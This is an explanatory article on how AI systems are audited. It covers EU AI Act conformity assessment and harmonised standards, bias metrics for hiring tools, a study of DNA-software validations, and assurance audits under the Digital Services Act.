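# How AI systems are audited: conformity assessment, bias tests, ranking metrics and incident reports

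## What it means to verify an AI system

AI auditing means examining an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable for the result. The systems audited include those that shortlist job applicants, score criminal defendants, recommend videos and read medical images. Regulators, consultancies, law firms, journalists, academics and campaign groups all do work under this name, and it varies widely. One auditor reads a company's risk-management files, while another sends hundreds of invented résumés through a screening tool and counts how many get through.

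### Audits, assessments and who performs them

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit broadly enough to cover both. Under their definition, an audit is an independent assessment, done by people who work separately from the engineers who built the system; a separate team inside the same company can qualify. It examines a specific, concrete system rather than a toy model trained for the research. It compares that system with stated expectations, which can range from a loose list of principles to a numerical threshold. Its purpose, stated or not, is accountability, meaning that the result should bear on a decision with consequences, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. A paper on fairness in the abstract falls outside the definition, however good its statistics. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the accountability their authors wanted.

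*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a narrower definition, reserving the word "audit" for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system and ends with a determination, such as a pass or a fail. The broader definition seems more useful, because the narrower one would exclude ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a recidivism score, which is among the most cited audits of any algorithm.

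*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing what a system or company is like. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification concerns past events or results already obtained, while validation concerns whether a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can therefore verify a hiring tool's error rate on last year's applicants, but a claim that the tool is fit for next year's applicants would need validation.

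The same standard defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, uses the term more narrowly. In the Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. Hiring tools are in this category, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of their obligations to 2 December 2027. The Act also divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a firm that sells résumé-screening software is a provider, and an employer that runs it on applicants is a deployer.

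Writers also sort audits by who performs them, but they use two conflicting vocabularies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) sets out the terms used in research on algorithms: a company's own staff perform first-party audits, contractors perform second-party audits, and people with no contractual tie to the company perform third-party audits. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer or a consumer organisation. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. A third party must be independent of the maker and have no interest as a user, but the definition allows a contract with the maker. A certification body that a manufacturer pays is therefore a third party in European product law and a second party in much of the research literature.

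The label "audit" has commercial value. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, promoted a peer-reviewed study of its software as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

### Model, product, use and consequences

Suppose a software firm builds a résumé-screening product on a licensed large language model and sells the product to a hospital that is recruiting nurses. The firm claims that its tool treats men and women alike. That claim could be about four different things, and it can be true of one and false of another.

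To test the model itself, a tester submits the same résumé twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the score hardly changes, the claim that the model treats them alike holds, at least for this version. Other versions may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran a similar test for race on fourteen language models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants.

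The product contains more than the model. A parser from another supplier first turns each résumé into a list of jobs and dates. Suppose it drops part-time jobs, which more of the women than the men in this applicant pool have held. The model then scores women on incomplete work histories, and the claim is false of the product although it remains true of the model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes real screening systems that combine parts from several vendors, which makes the source of a bias hard to isolate. Auditors still spend most of their effort on the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. They also point to a study of melanoma-detection software that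 is presented as a system audit but reports only model-level measures.

Even after the firm repairs the parser and the tool treats men and women alike, the hospital's use of it is still biased, because recruiters overrule low scores more often for men than for women. A researcher examining this level has to observe the recruiters as well as the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) does so at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can check a list of AI recommendations or skip it. The study compares the gender balance of the AI's list alone, of the candidates recruiters find unaided, and of those they choose after seeing the list. It did not randomly assign recruiters to use or skip the list, so differences between the jobs could explain part of any gap.

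The last thing to verify is the system's consequences for people. Suppose the recruiters change their behaviour and the hospital now shortlists men and women at the same rate. The tool also requires a long online form, which applicants caring for children abandon more often. Shortlisting rates include only completed applications, so they stay equal even though fewer women become nurses at this hospital.

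Published tests reach different points along this chain. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) altered names and other cues in 572 English résumés and found small but measurable biases in the models it tested. It states that these are responses to controlled changes, and that they do not show effects on real applicants or hiring or certify any model as fair. *Better Together* (2025) comes closer to measuring consequences. Across two experiments, finalists chosen with information from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé. Passing is an outcome for both applicants and the employer, but it does not show how a career will go.

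### Four measures from one table

Most claims about a system's performance come down to a few fractions. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the hospital, that 200 of them would do the job well, and that the tool sorts them like this:

| | Tool advances | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Unsuitable | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is (140 + 720) / 1,000, or 86%. The false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool advances, is 80 / 800, or 10%. The false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects, is 60 / 200, or 30%. Precision, the share of advanced applicants who are suitable, is 140 / 220, or about 64%.

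A suitable nurse cares about the false negative rate, since it is her chance of being wrongly rejected, while the manager who interviews the shortlist cares about precision. Accuracy is a poor measure for both of them. Because 800 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable, a tool that rejected everybody would be 80% accurate.

Precision also depends on who applies. If a second hospital uses the tool with both error rates unchanged, but only 50 of its 1,000 applicants are suitable, the tool advances 35 suitable people and 95 unsuitable ones. Precision falls to 27%, while accuracy rises to 89%. A claim about the quality of the tool's shortlists that was true at the first hospital is therefore false at the second, even though the software is the same.

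Averages can also hide differences between groups. If half of the 200 suitable applicants at the first hospital are women, the 60 wrongful rejections might fall on 20 men and 40 women, which gives false negative rates of 20% and 40% with no change in overall accuracy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how developers long judged their systems by a single number such as overall accuracy, and how fairness research grew out of the discovery that a system can be accurate on average and still fail particular groups. ProPublica's finding concerned one cell of such a table: the recidivism score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at a higher rate than White defendants.

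### Whether the number measures what it is said to measure

Every figure in the table depends on how somebody defined "suitable". If the software firm marked as suitable those applicants whom the hospital's recruiters had shortlisted the year before, then 86% is the tool's rate of agreement with those recruiters, and it may have little to do with nursing. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a number measures what its users take it to measure. A score can lack validity even if it comes out the same every time.

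Hiring makes the problem worse, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The 60 wrongful rejections in the invented table would be very hard to count in practice. The interview results in *Better Together* are a form of precision, with "passes the final interview" standing in for "suitable". A pass rate among finalists doesn't measure how many good candidates never became finalists.

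An AI system's score can measure the wrong thing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models choose between résumés and found that the models preferred text they had written themselves to text by people or other models, even when the quality of the content was held constant. Against human-written résumés, the self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. A score meant to judge the applicant therefore partly reflects which chatbot the applicant used.

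Bias tests, like the tools they examine, need to measure what they claim to measure. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* signalled each group with two names, which a language model had generated following American and British conventions, so the "gender bias" it found is strictly a response to a handful of names. Whole audits can also fail to measure what they should. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, read five audits of software that compares DNA samples for criminal courts. The laboratory analyst who runs this software first estimates how many people contributed to a sample, and that estimate strongly affects the output. The relevant audit standard envisages tests of the wider system, including the analyst. All five audits could count as compliant, yet they mostly tested the software on its own.

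### Where the instruments came from

Conformity assessment comes from product-safety law. Its ISO/IEC vocabulary grew from a short list of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. The AI Act applies the method to software, including the CE mark, which a maker uses to indicate that its product meets European requirements. AI auditing also borrows from financial auditing, in which a professional examines a company's records and vouches for its statements. American law has governed financial auditing since the Securities Act of 1933, with major additions in 2002 and 2010.

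Discrimination testing is also called auditing, but it has a separate history. *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides from Penn HCI, dates its start to the 1960s, when the British parliament mandated oversight of anti-discrimination legislation. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the test itself to economists at the US housing department, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and compared the replies. The name-swapping tests of language models descend directly from these experiments.

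Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing the same to internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system. The airline's staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they arranged for that flight to be one of American's own. They called this "screen science". In 1984 the US regulator required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The economists who ran the housing tests wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much to the result. An audit of a modern platform names one company, which then has a stake in the finding.

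Incident reports follow the practice of industries such as aviation, where investigators work backwards from a failure to its causes. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, analysts blamed a control software update released without adequate review and a lack of training that left pilots unable to counter the software's errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the training gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that in many sectors independent oversight began only after a major disaster.

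### Six views and three disputes

From these origins come six views of what it takes to verify an AI system.

- Product regulators want proof, before a system goes on sale, that it meets written requirements.
- Professional auditors examine the company, including its records, its controls and the truth of its claims.
- Specialists in discrimination compare how groups of people fare, often with the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.
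- Researchers who study search engines and feeds measure what reaches people's screens, and how much exposure, or likely attention, each item gets from its position.
- Safety investigators collect reports of harm and near misses, and treat failures in actual use as the evidence that counts.
- Social scientists study the staff, rules and institutions around a system, because the same software can do different things in different hands.

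Their adherents disagree on three questions. The first is whether an auditor can rely on sending inputs and reading outputs, or must also see the code, the data and the company's files. The second is whether an audit is still reliable when the company wants to pass and may have chosen and paid the auditor. The third is whether good test results predict good consequences for the people the system is used on.

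## Checking a system against written requirements before it is sold

Product regulators treat an AI system much as they treat a lift or a pacemaker. The law sets requirements, and the one company responsible for the product must show, before the first sale, that the product meets them.

This approach makes most sense where people cannot see what a system does to them. A nurse rejected by a screening tool gets the same email as one rejected by a recruiter, so she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Checks that begin with a complaint or a journalist's curiosity will miss most of these systems, while a check before sale reaches all of them, including those no researcher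 would choose to study.

Conformity assessment also settles who is responsible. The invented hospital tool contains parts from several suppliers, each of whom could blame the others for a biased shortlist. Under the AI Act, the firm that sells the product under its own name is responsible for all of it. The same requirements apply in all 27 member states, so the firm does the assessment once, and competitors cannot undercut it by skipping the assessment in a country with laxer rules.

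### Which systems count as high-risk

The provider first works out whether the EU AI Act treats its system as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. For example, the AI in a surgical robot is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law already requires a third-party assessment of the robot. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

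Both routes into the high-risk category have exceptions. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, and a tool that scores job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

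### What the provider has to show

The firm that makes the hospital's screening tool therefore has to meet the full set of requirements. Article 9 of the Act requires it to run a risk-management process throughout the product's life. The firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Under Article 10, the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm must also check the data for bias and correct any it finds.

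The tool must keep automatic logs and come with instructions for the hospital that state the tool's purpose and accuracy. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets recruiters understand the tool's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. For example, it sets no minimum accuracy for a hiring tool and no maximum gap between the false negative rates for men and women.

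The firm records its evidence in the technical documentation, which covers design choices, the origin of the data, the oversight measures, a plan for monitoring the tool after sale, and signed and dated test reports. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that specify who in the company designs, tests, documents and answers for the product. The supplier of the language model holds some of the evidence. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching that duty.

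### Who checks the provider's work

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own work without sending the documentation to anyone else for approval. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and it has certain rights to see the data and the model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A system that passes receives a certificate, valid for at most four years for Annex III uses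 and five for products. The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically.

The choice between the two procedures often depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. The law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirements they cover. If these standards are not produced, the Commission can write substitutes, called common specifications.

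| System | Who assesses it | Obligations start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and the other Annex III uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body, or a public authority for police and immigration systems | 2 December 2027 |
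| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law names; where that law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, the standards or specifications applied must also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system | 2 August 2028 |

The maker of a hiring tool therefore always assesses its own product. This may not count as an audit under the definition that Birhane and colleagues use, because Annex VI does not require the assessors to work separately from the engineers. The Act's preamble defends self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, because existing certifiers had experience with product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk. National authorities can demand the documentation after the sale, and fines for providers reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers deter providers only if authorities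 use them, and member states have been slow to set up those authorities.

### Declaration, CE mark and reassessment

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, accepting responsibility for the system's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. It then applies the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software, and registers itself and its Annex III system in the EU database before the first sale. Police and migration systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers. After the sale, providers must report serious incidents, and some deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it.

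The declaration covers the system as the provider assessed it. Under the Act, a later change that the assessment did not foresee is a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and the system must then be assessed again. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment, as long as the provider described the expected changes in advance. The screening firm will have to consider whether a new assessment is needed every time its supplier retires a version of the language model. The comparison of fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* showed that a new version may treat names differently, so a firm that switches without retesting would be relying on evidence about another system. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, becomes its provider and takes over these obligations.

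### Harmonised standards

The Act requires a firm's data to be "sufficiently representative", but the firm still has to decide how to measure representativeness and what level is sufficient. Harmonised standards are meant to answer such questions. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only then places a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

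Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal of the European Union. An authority that doubts this has to show where the system falls short. Providers may meet the Act's requirements in some other way, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

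The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The first standard to be finished covers quality management systems. The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* from Digital Policy Alert. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the status of the others on 10 July. In the table, "pr" marks a draft.

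| Subject | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In July: public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In July: public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In July: public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | In July: public consultation until 16 July |
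| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | In July: consultation over, comments under review before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In July: with the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In July: with the Commission, consultation expected in September |

EN 18286, the quality management standard, tells a company how to organise governance, documentation and control over a product's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to compliance for providers, but its claim that "this standard changes everything" seems too strong. EN 18286 can help the screening firm show that it has a procedure for testing bias. The matching standard on bias would help the firm decide what a good test is, but it was among the last scheduled. If consultation on that draft began in September 2026 as planned, about fifteen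 months remained for comments, a vote, publication and the Commission's review before the hiring rules start. EN 18286 took three months just to get from adoption to the Official Journal.

The law firm CMS reports that the fast track also cuts the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the technical committee warned it could undermine consensus. Outsiders can't easily judge what is lost because the drafting is confidential, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that private bodies were writing standards with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent and inclusive. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding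 maladministration, but the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, called for more openness.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

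### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk obligations were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. European Union lawmakers explained in the preamble that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, that national authorities had been set up late, and that keeping the original dates would have raised compliance costs too much.

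A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without an assessment, as long as its design does not change significantly. A firm that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could use this exemption. It may not last long for software built on a language model that its supplier keeps replacing. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

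Other amendments reduce the work. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission will also specify where the law covering a product already gives equal protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited.

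Testers usually need to know who belongs to an ethnic group or is disabled to find out whether a tool disadvantages those people, but European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process the data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. The permission applies only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not pass them on. The article does not require deployers or the makers of other systems to run bias tests.

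Notified bodies are also in short supply. Team-NB, which represents Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, pointed out in its response to the proposal that legislators had largely wasted almost two years in which they could have prepared to designate notified bodies for AI. It expected designation to begin in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, and Team-NB warned of bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier route to designation, but its timetable is hard to dispute.

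The lack of standards makes the shortage worse. Makers of biometric systems, and of products covered by laws that allow self-assessment, can avoid using a notified body only if they apply standards or common specifications in full. When neither exists, more providers need a notified body, and Team-NB notes that each assessment also takes more work.

The final regulation partly addresses these complaints. A body can apply once to assess AI under both a product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for a single application, and a new list of codes specifies which types of AI each body is competent to assess. Bodies that already assess products under certain EU laws may also assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the Act, provided that earlier checks covered certain requirements on their independence and competence. The preamble allows this for 18 months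 from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The interim period therefore ends about six months before the obligations for products begin, when demand for assessments is likely to be highest.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act. The lawmakers' reasons for delay are convincing with respect to companies, because nobody can follow a standard that does not exist. But employers are still using screening tools, and applicants have to wait sixteen months longer for the protection that the Act promised them.

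### What compliance costs, and who pays

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Five years later, the lawmakers who postponed the obligations wrote that the burden was "heavier than expected". They blamed the late standards and authorities, and said the level of protection should stay the same.

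The procedure is hardest to justify for small companies. A quality management system costs about the same to set up whether a firm sells five licences or five thousand, so a start-up pays more per sale than a large rival. Start-ups also have to hire consultants to interpret vague rules, which established companies can leave to their compliance staff. Some start-ups may therefore never launch a product that would have been better than what recruiters use now.

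When a maker skips the paperwork, a bad system can still harm rejected applicants and refused borrowers, who have no say in its purchase. Standards can also save money. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. CEN-CENELEC likewise argues that they give companies legal certainty. Delay also penalises the firms that had prepared for August 2026.

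Neither side has good figures, because no provider has yet had to comply. Most of the complaints in the 2026 preamble are about uncertainty, which finished standards would reduce. It is harder to say whether a company that pays for compliance ends up with a better product.

### When an audit can comply and still fall short

The study of DNA software by Jin and colleagues, published in April 2026, is a good test of this, because the standard it examines has been in force since 2020. ASB 018, which a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences publishes, tells crime laboratories how to validate probabilistic genotyping software before they use it in casework. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio:

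LR = P(evidence, if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence, if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A high ratio for somebody who did not contribute can help convict an innocent person. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its developers.

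Courts consider validation when deciding whether to admit the software's results. In two federal cases, judges excluded the results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another, the judge treated compliance with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence. A standard that lets weak validations pass could therefore affect verdicts.

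Jin and colleagues collected the five validation reports they could find in a public repository, which came from four laboratories and totaled more than 280 pages. They extracted every requirement in the standard that contains the word "shall", read ambiguous ones as permissively as possible, and searched each report for passages that could satisfy them. By this test, all five reports complied. The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what a validation is supposed to achieve, and compared the reports with those aims at five stages, from choosing what to test to publishing the results.

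Analysts have to give the software an estimate of the number of contributors to a mixture. In one of the New York laboratory's validations, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some false negatives followed. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested the software's error rates using the true number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. The standard permits this because it covers accuracy and the user's inputs in separate requirements and does not require laboratories to measure how the inputs affect accuracy.

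The standard also mentions "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any down. In Maryland's tests the highest false positive rate was 1.3% and the highest false negative rate was 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not stated what it expected. A New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The standard calls for "sufficient" studies but does not define the word. To check whether repeated runs give the same answer, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. None of the five reports used the observed errors to limit the types of DNA sample for which the software may be used, although setting such limits is the main purpose of the testing.

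In two reports, a copyright notice or a covering memo suggests that the software's developer did part or all of the work. The standard does not forbid that either.

A stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five predate the standard. The researchers would expect around a hundred such reports to exist, but the repository held only five, so the sample may not be typical. The study establishes that the standard's wording allows a poor validation to pass, but not that the software gave a wrong answer in any actual case. Since laboratories that had never followed the standard could be said to meet it, it probably required little beyond what they were already doing.

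The AI Act avoids some of these faults. It assigns each duty to a provider, a deployer or another named party. It also requires tests against thresholds that the provider sets in advance, which ASB 018 does not require. But the provider of a hiring tool chooses those thresholds itself, and under internal control no outsider has to agree that they are strict enough. The provider could allow a large gap between men and women, test the software without any recruiters, and still sign its declaration in good faith.

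The standards on bias and data quality could close this gap if their wording is strict enough. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard name who must do each task, set a minimum for what they must do, and require the preparatory steps that later ones depend on. A good rule on bias would require the provider to state the largest acceptable gap in false negative rates before testing, measure the actual gap with recruiters using the tool, and name the kinds of applicant for whom the tool is not reliable enough. A rule that only required the provider to "address" bias would repeat ASB 018's mistake. Jin and colleagues also recommend involving people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers for DNA standards, because users have an interest in flexible wording. In hiring, that would mean giving job applicants and trade unions a say in the drafts.

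## Having professional auditors examine the company

Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool assesses one product before selling it. Accountancy firms offer a different check, modelled on the audit of a company's accounts, in which a qualified outside firm examines the company behind the product. Each year, the firm establishes whether the company has the procedures it claims to have, tests whether staff follow them, and signs an opinion.

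One argument for using professional auditors is that platforms make too many decisions for an outsider to check one by one. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of platform audits, compares the problem to banking, where auditors examine a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious activity rather than every transaction.

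Auditors can also request information that journalists and academics never see. When FTI Consulting audited the social network X in 2024, X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it failed to produce the assessment. An outsider with no right to the company's files could hardly have uncovered this. Albert describes the episode in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

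### How an assurance engagement works

Most auditors of large platforms follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Assurance means that an independent expert gathers evidence about another party's claim and signs a conclusion about it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques for gathering that evidence, all of which come from financial auditing. Suppose the firm that makes the hospital's screening tool claims to test every new version of its language model for gaps between men and women.

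- Inspection means reading records. The auditor compares the firm's list of model versions with its file of test reports.
- Observation means watching people work. The auditor sits beside an engineer who is running the test.
- Inquiry means asking those who know. The auditor asks managers who can release a version that failed.
- Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party. The auditor asks the model's supplier when it changed the model.
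- Re-performance means repeating a procedure independently. The auditor runs last month's test again and compares the results.

If the supplier changed the model twelve times and the firm has eleven test reports, its procedure failed once, and the auditor has to judge how much that matters.

Control-based testing examines the procedures that are supposed to keep a company compliant. Substantive testing examines outcomes. For example, the auditor might sample rejected applications and check whether each applicant received the explanation the firm promises. Reliable controls reduce the need for substantive tests, which makes it practical to audit a very large company. But if nothing defines a good bias test, the screening firm could test for bias by comparing two names on ten résumés, and the auditor could truthfully report that the firm followed this procedure every time.

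Auditors give one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all important respects. With limited assurance, which takes less work, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

### Certifying a management system

A company can also hire a certification body to examine how it manages AI in general. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which follows the pattern of older ISO standards on quality and information security. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. The standard also lists controls, such as recording where data came from, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The certifier reads the company's documents and then checks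 whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular product works well or treats people fairly, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. Two certified firms could sell screening tools with false negative rates of 5% and 40%. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a hospital should check that it covers the work of the team behind the hospital's tool. International rules for certification bodies forbid companies to put a management-system certification mark on a product, since buyers could think the product itself had been tested.

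### The audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, has put company audits into practice on a large scale. Under Article 37, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who lacks the evidence to decide can withhold a conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion. Any conclusion other than fully positive must come with recommendations.

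The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and the relationship may last no more than ten consecutive years. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits require reasonable assurance, which is a high standard, and Deloitte noted that the final version kept this requirement. Zornetta points out that there are few precedents for applying it to this kind of qualitative material, even in environmental and social reporting.

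Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round, whose reports appeared in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The figures below for overall opinions in the first round come from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff. The other figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

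| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 0 | 1 (Snapchat) |
| No overall opinion | 0 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
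| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A few failed obligations are enough to make an overall opinion negative, so eighteen negative reports out of nineteen does not necessarily mean that the services failed most of their obligations. In the second round, auditors reached negative conclusions on only 6% of individual obligations, yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall. X did not fail any obligations in that round, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open.

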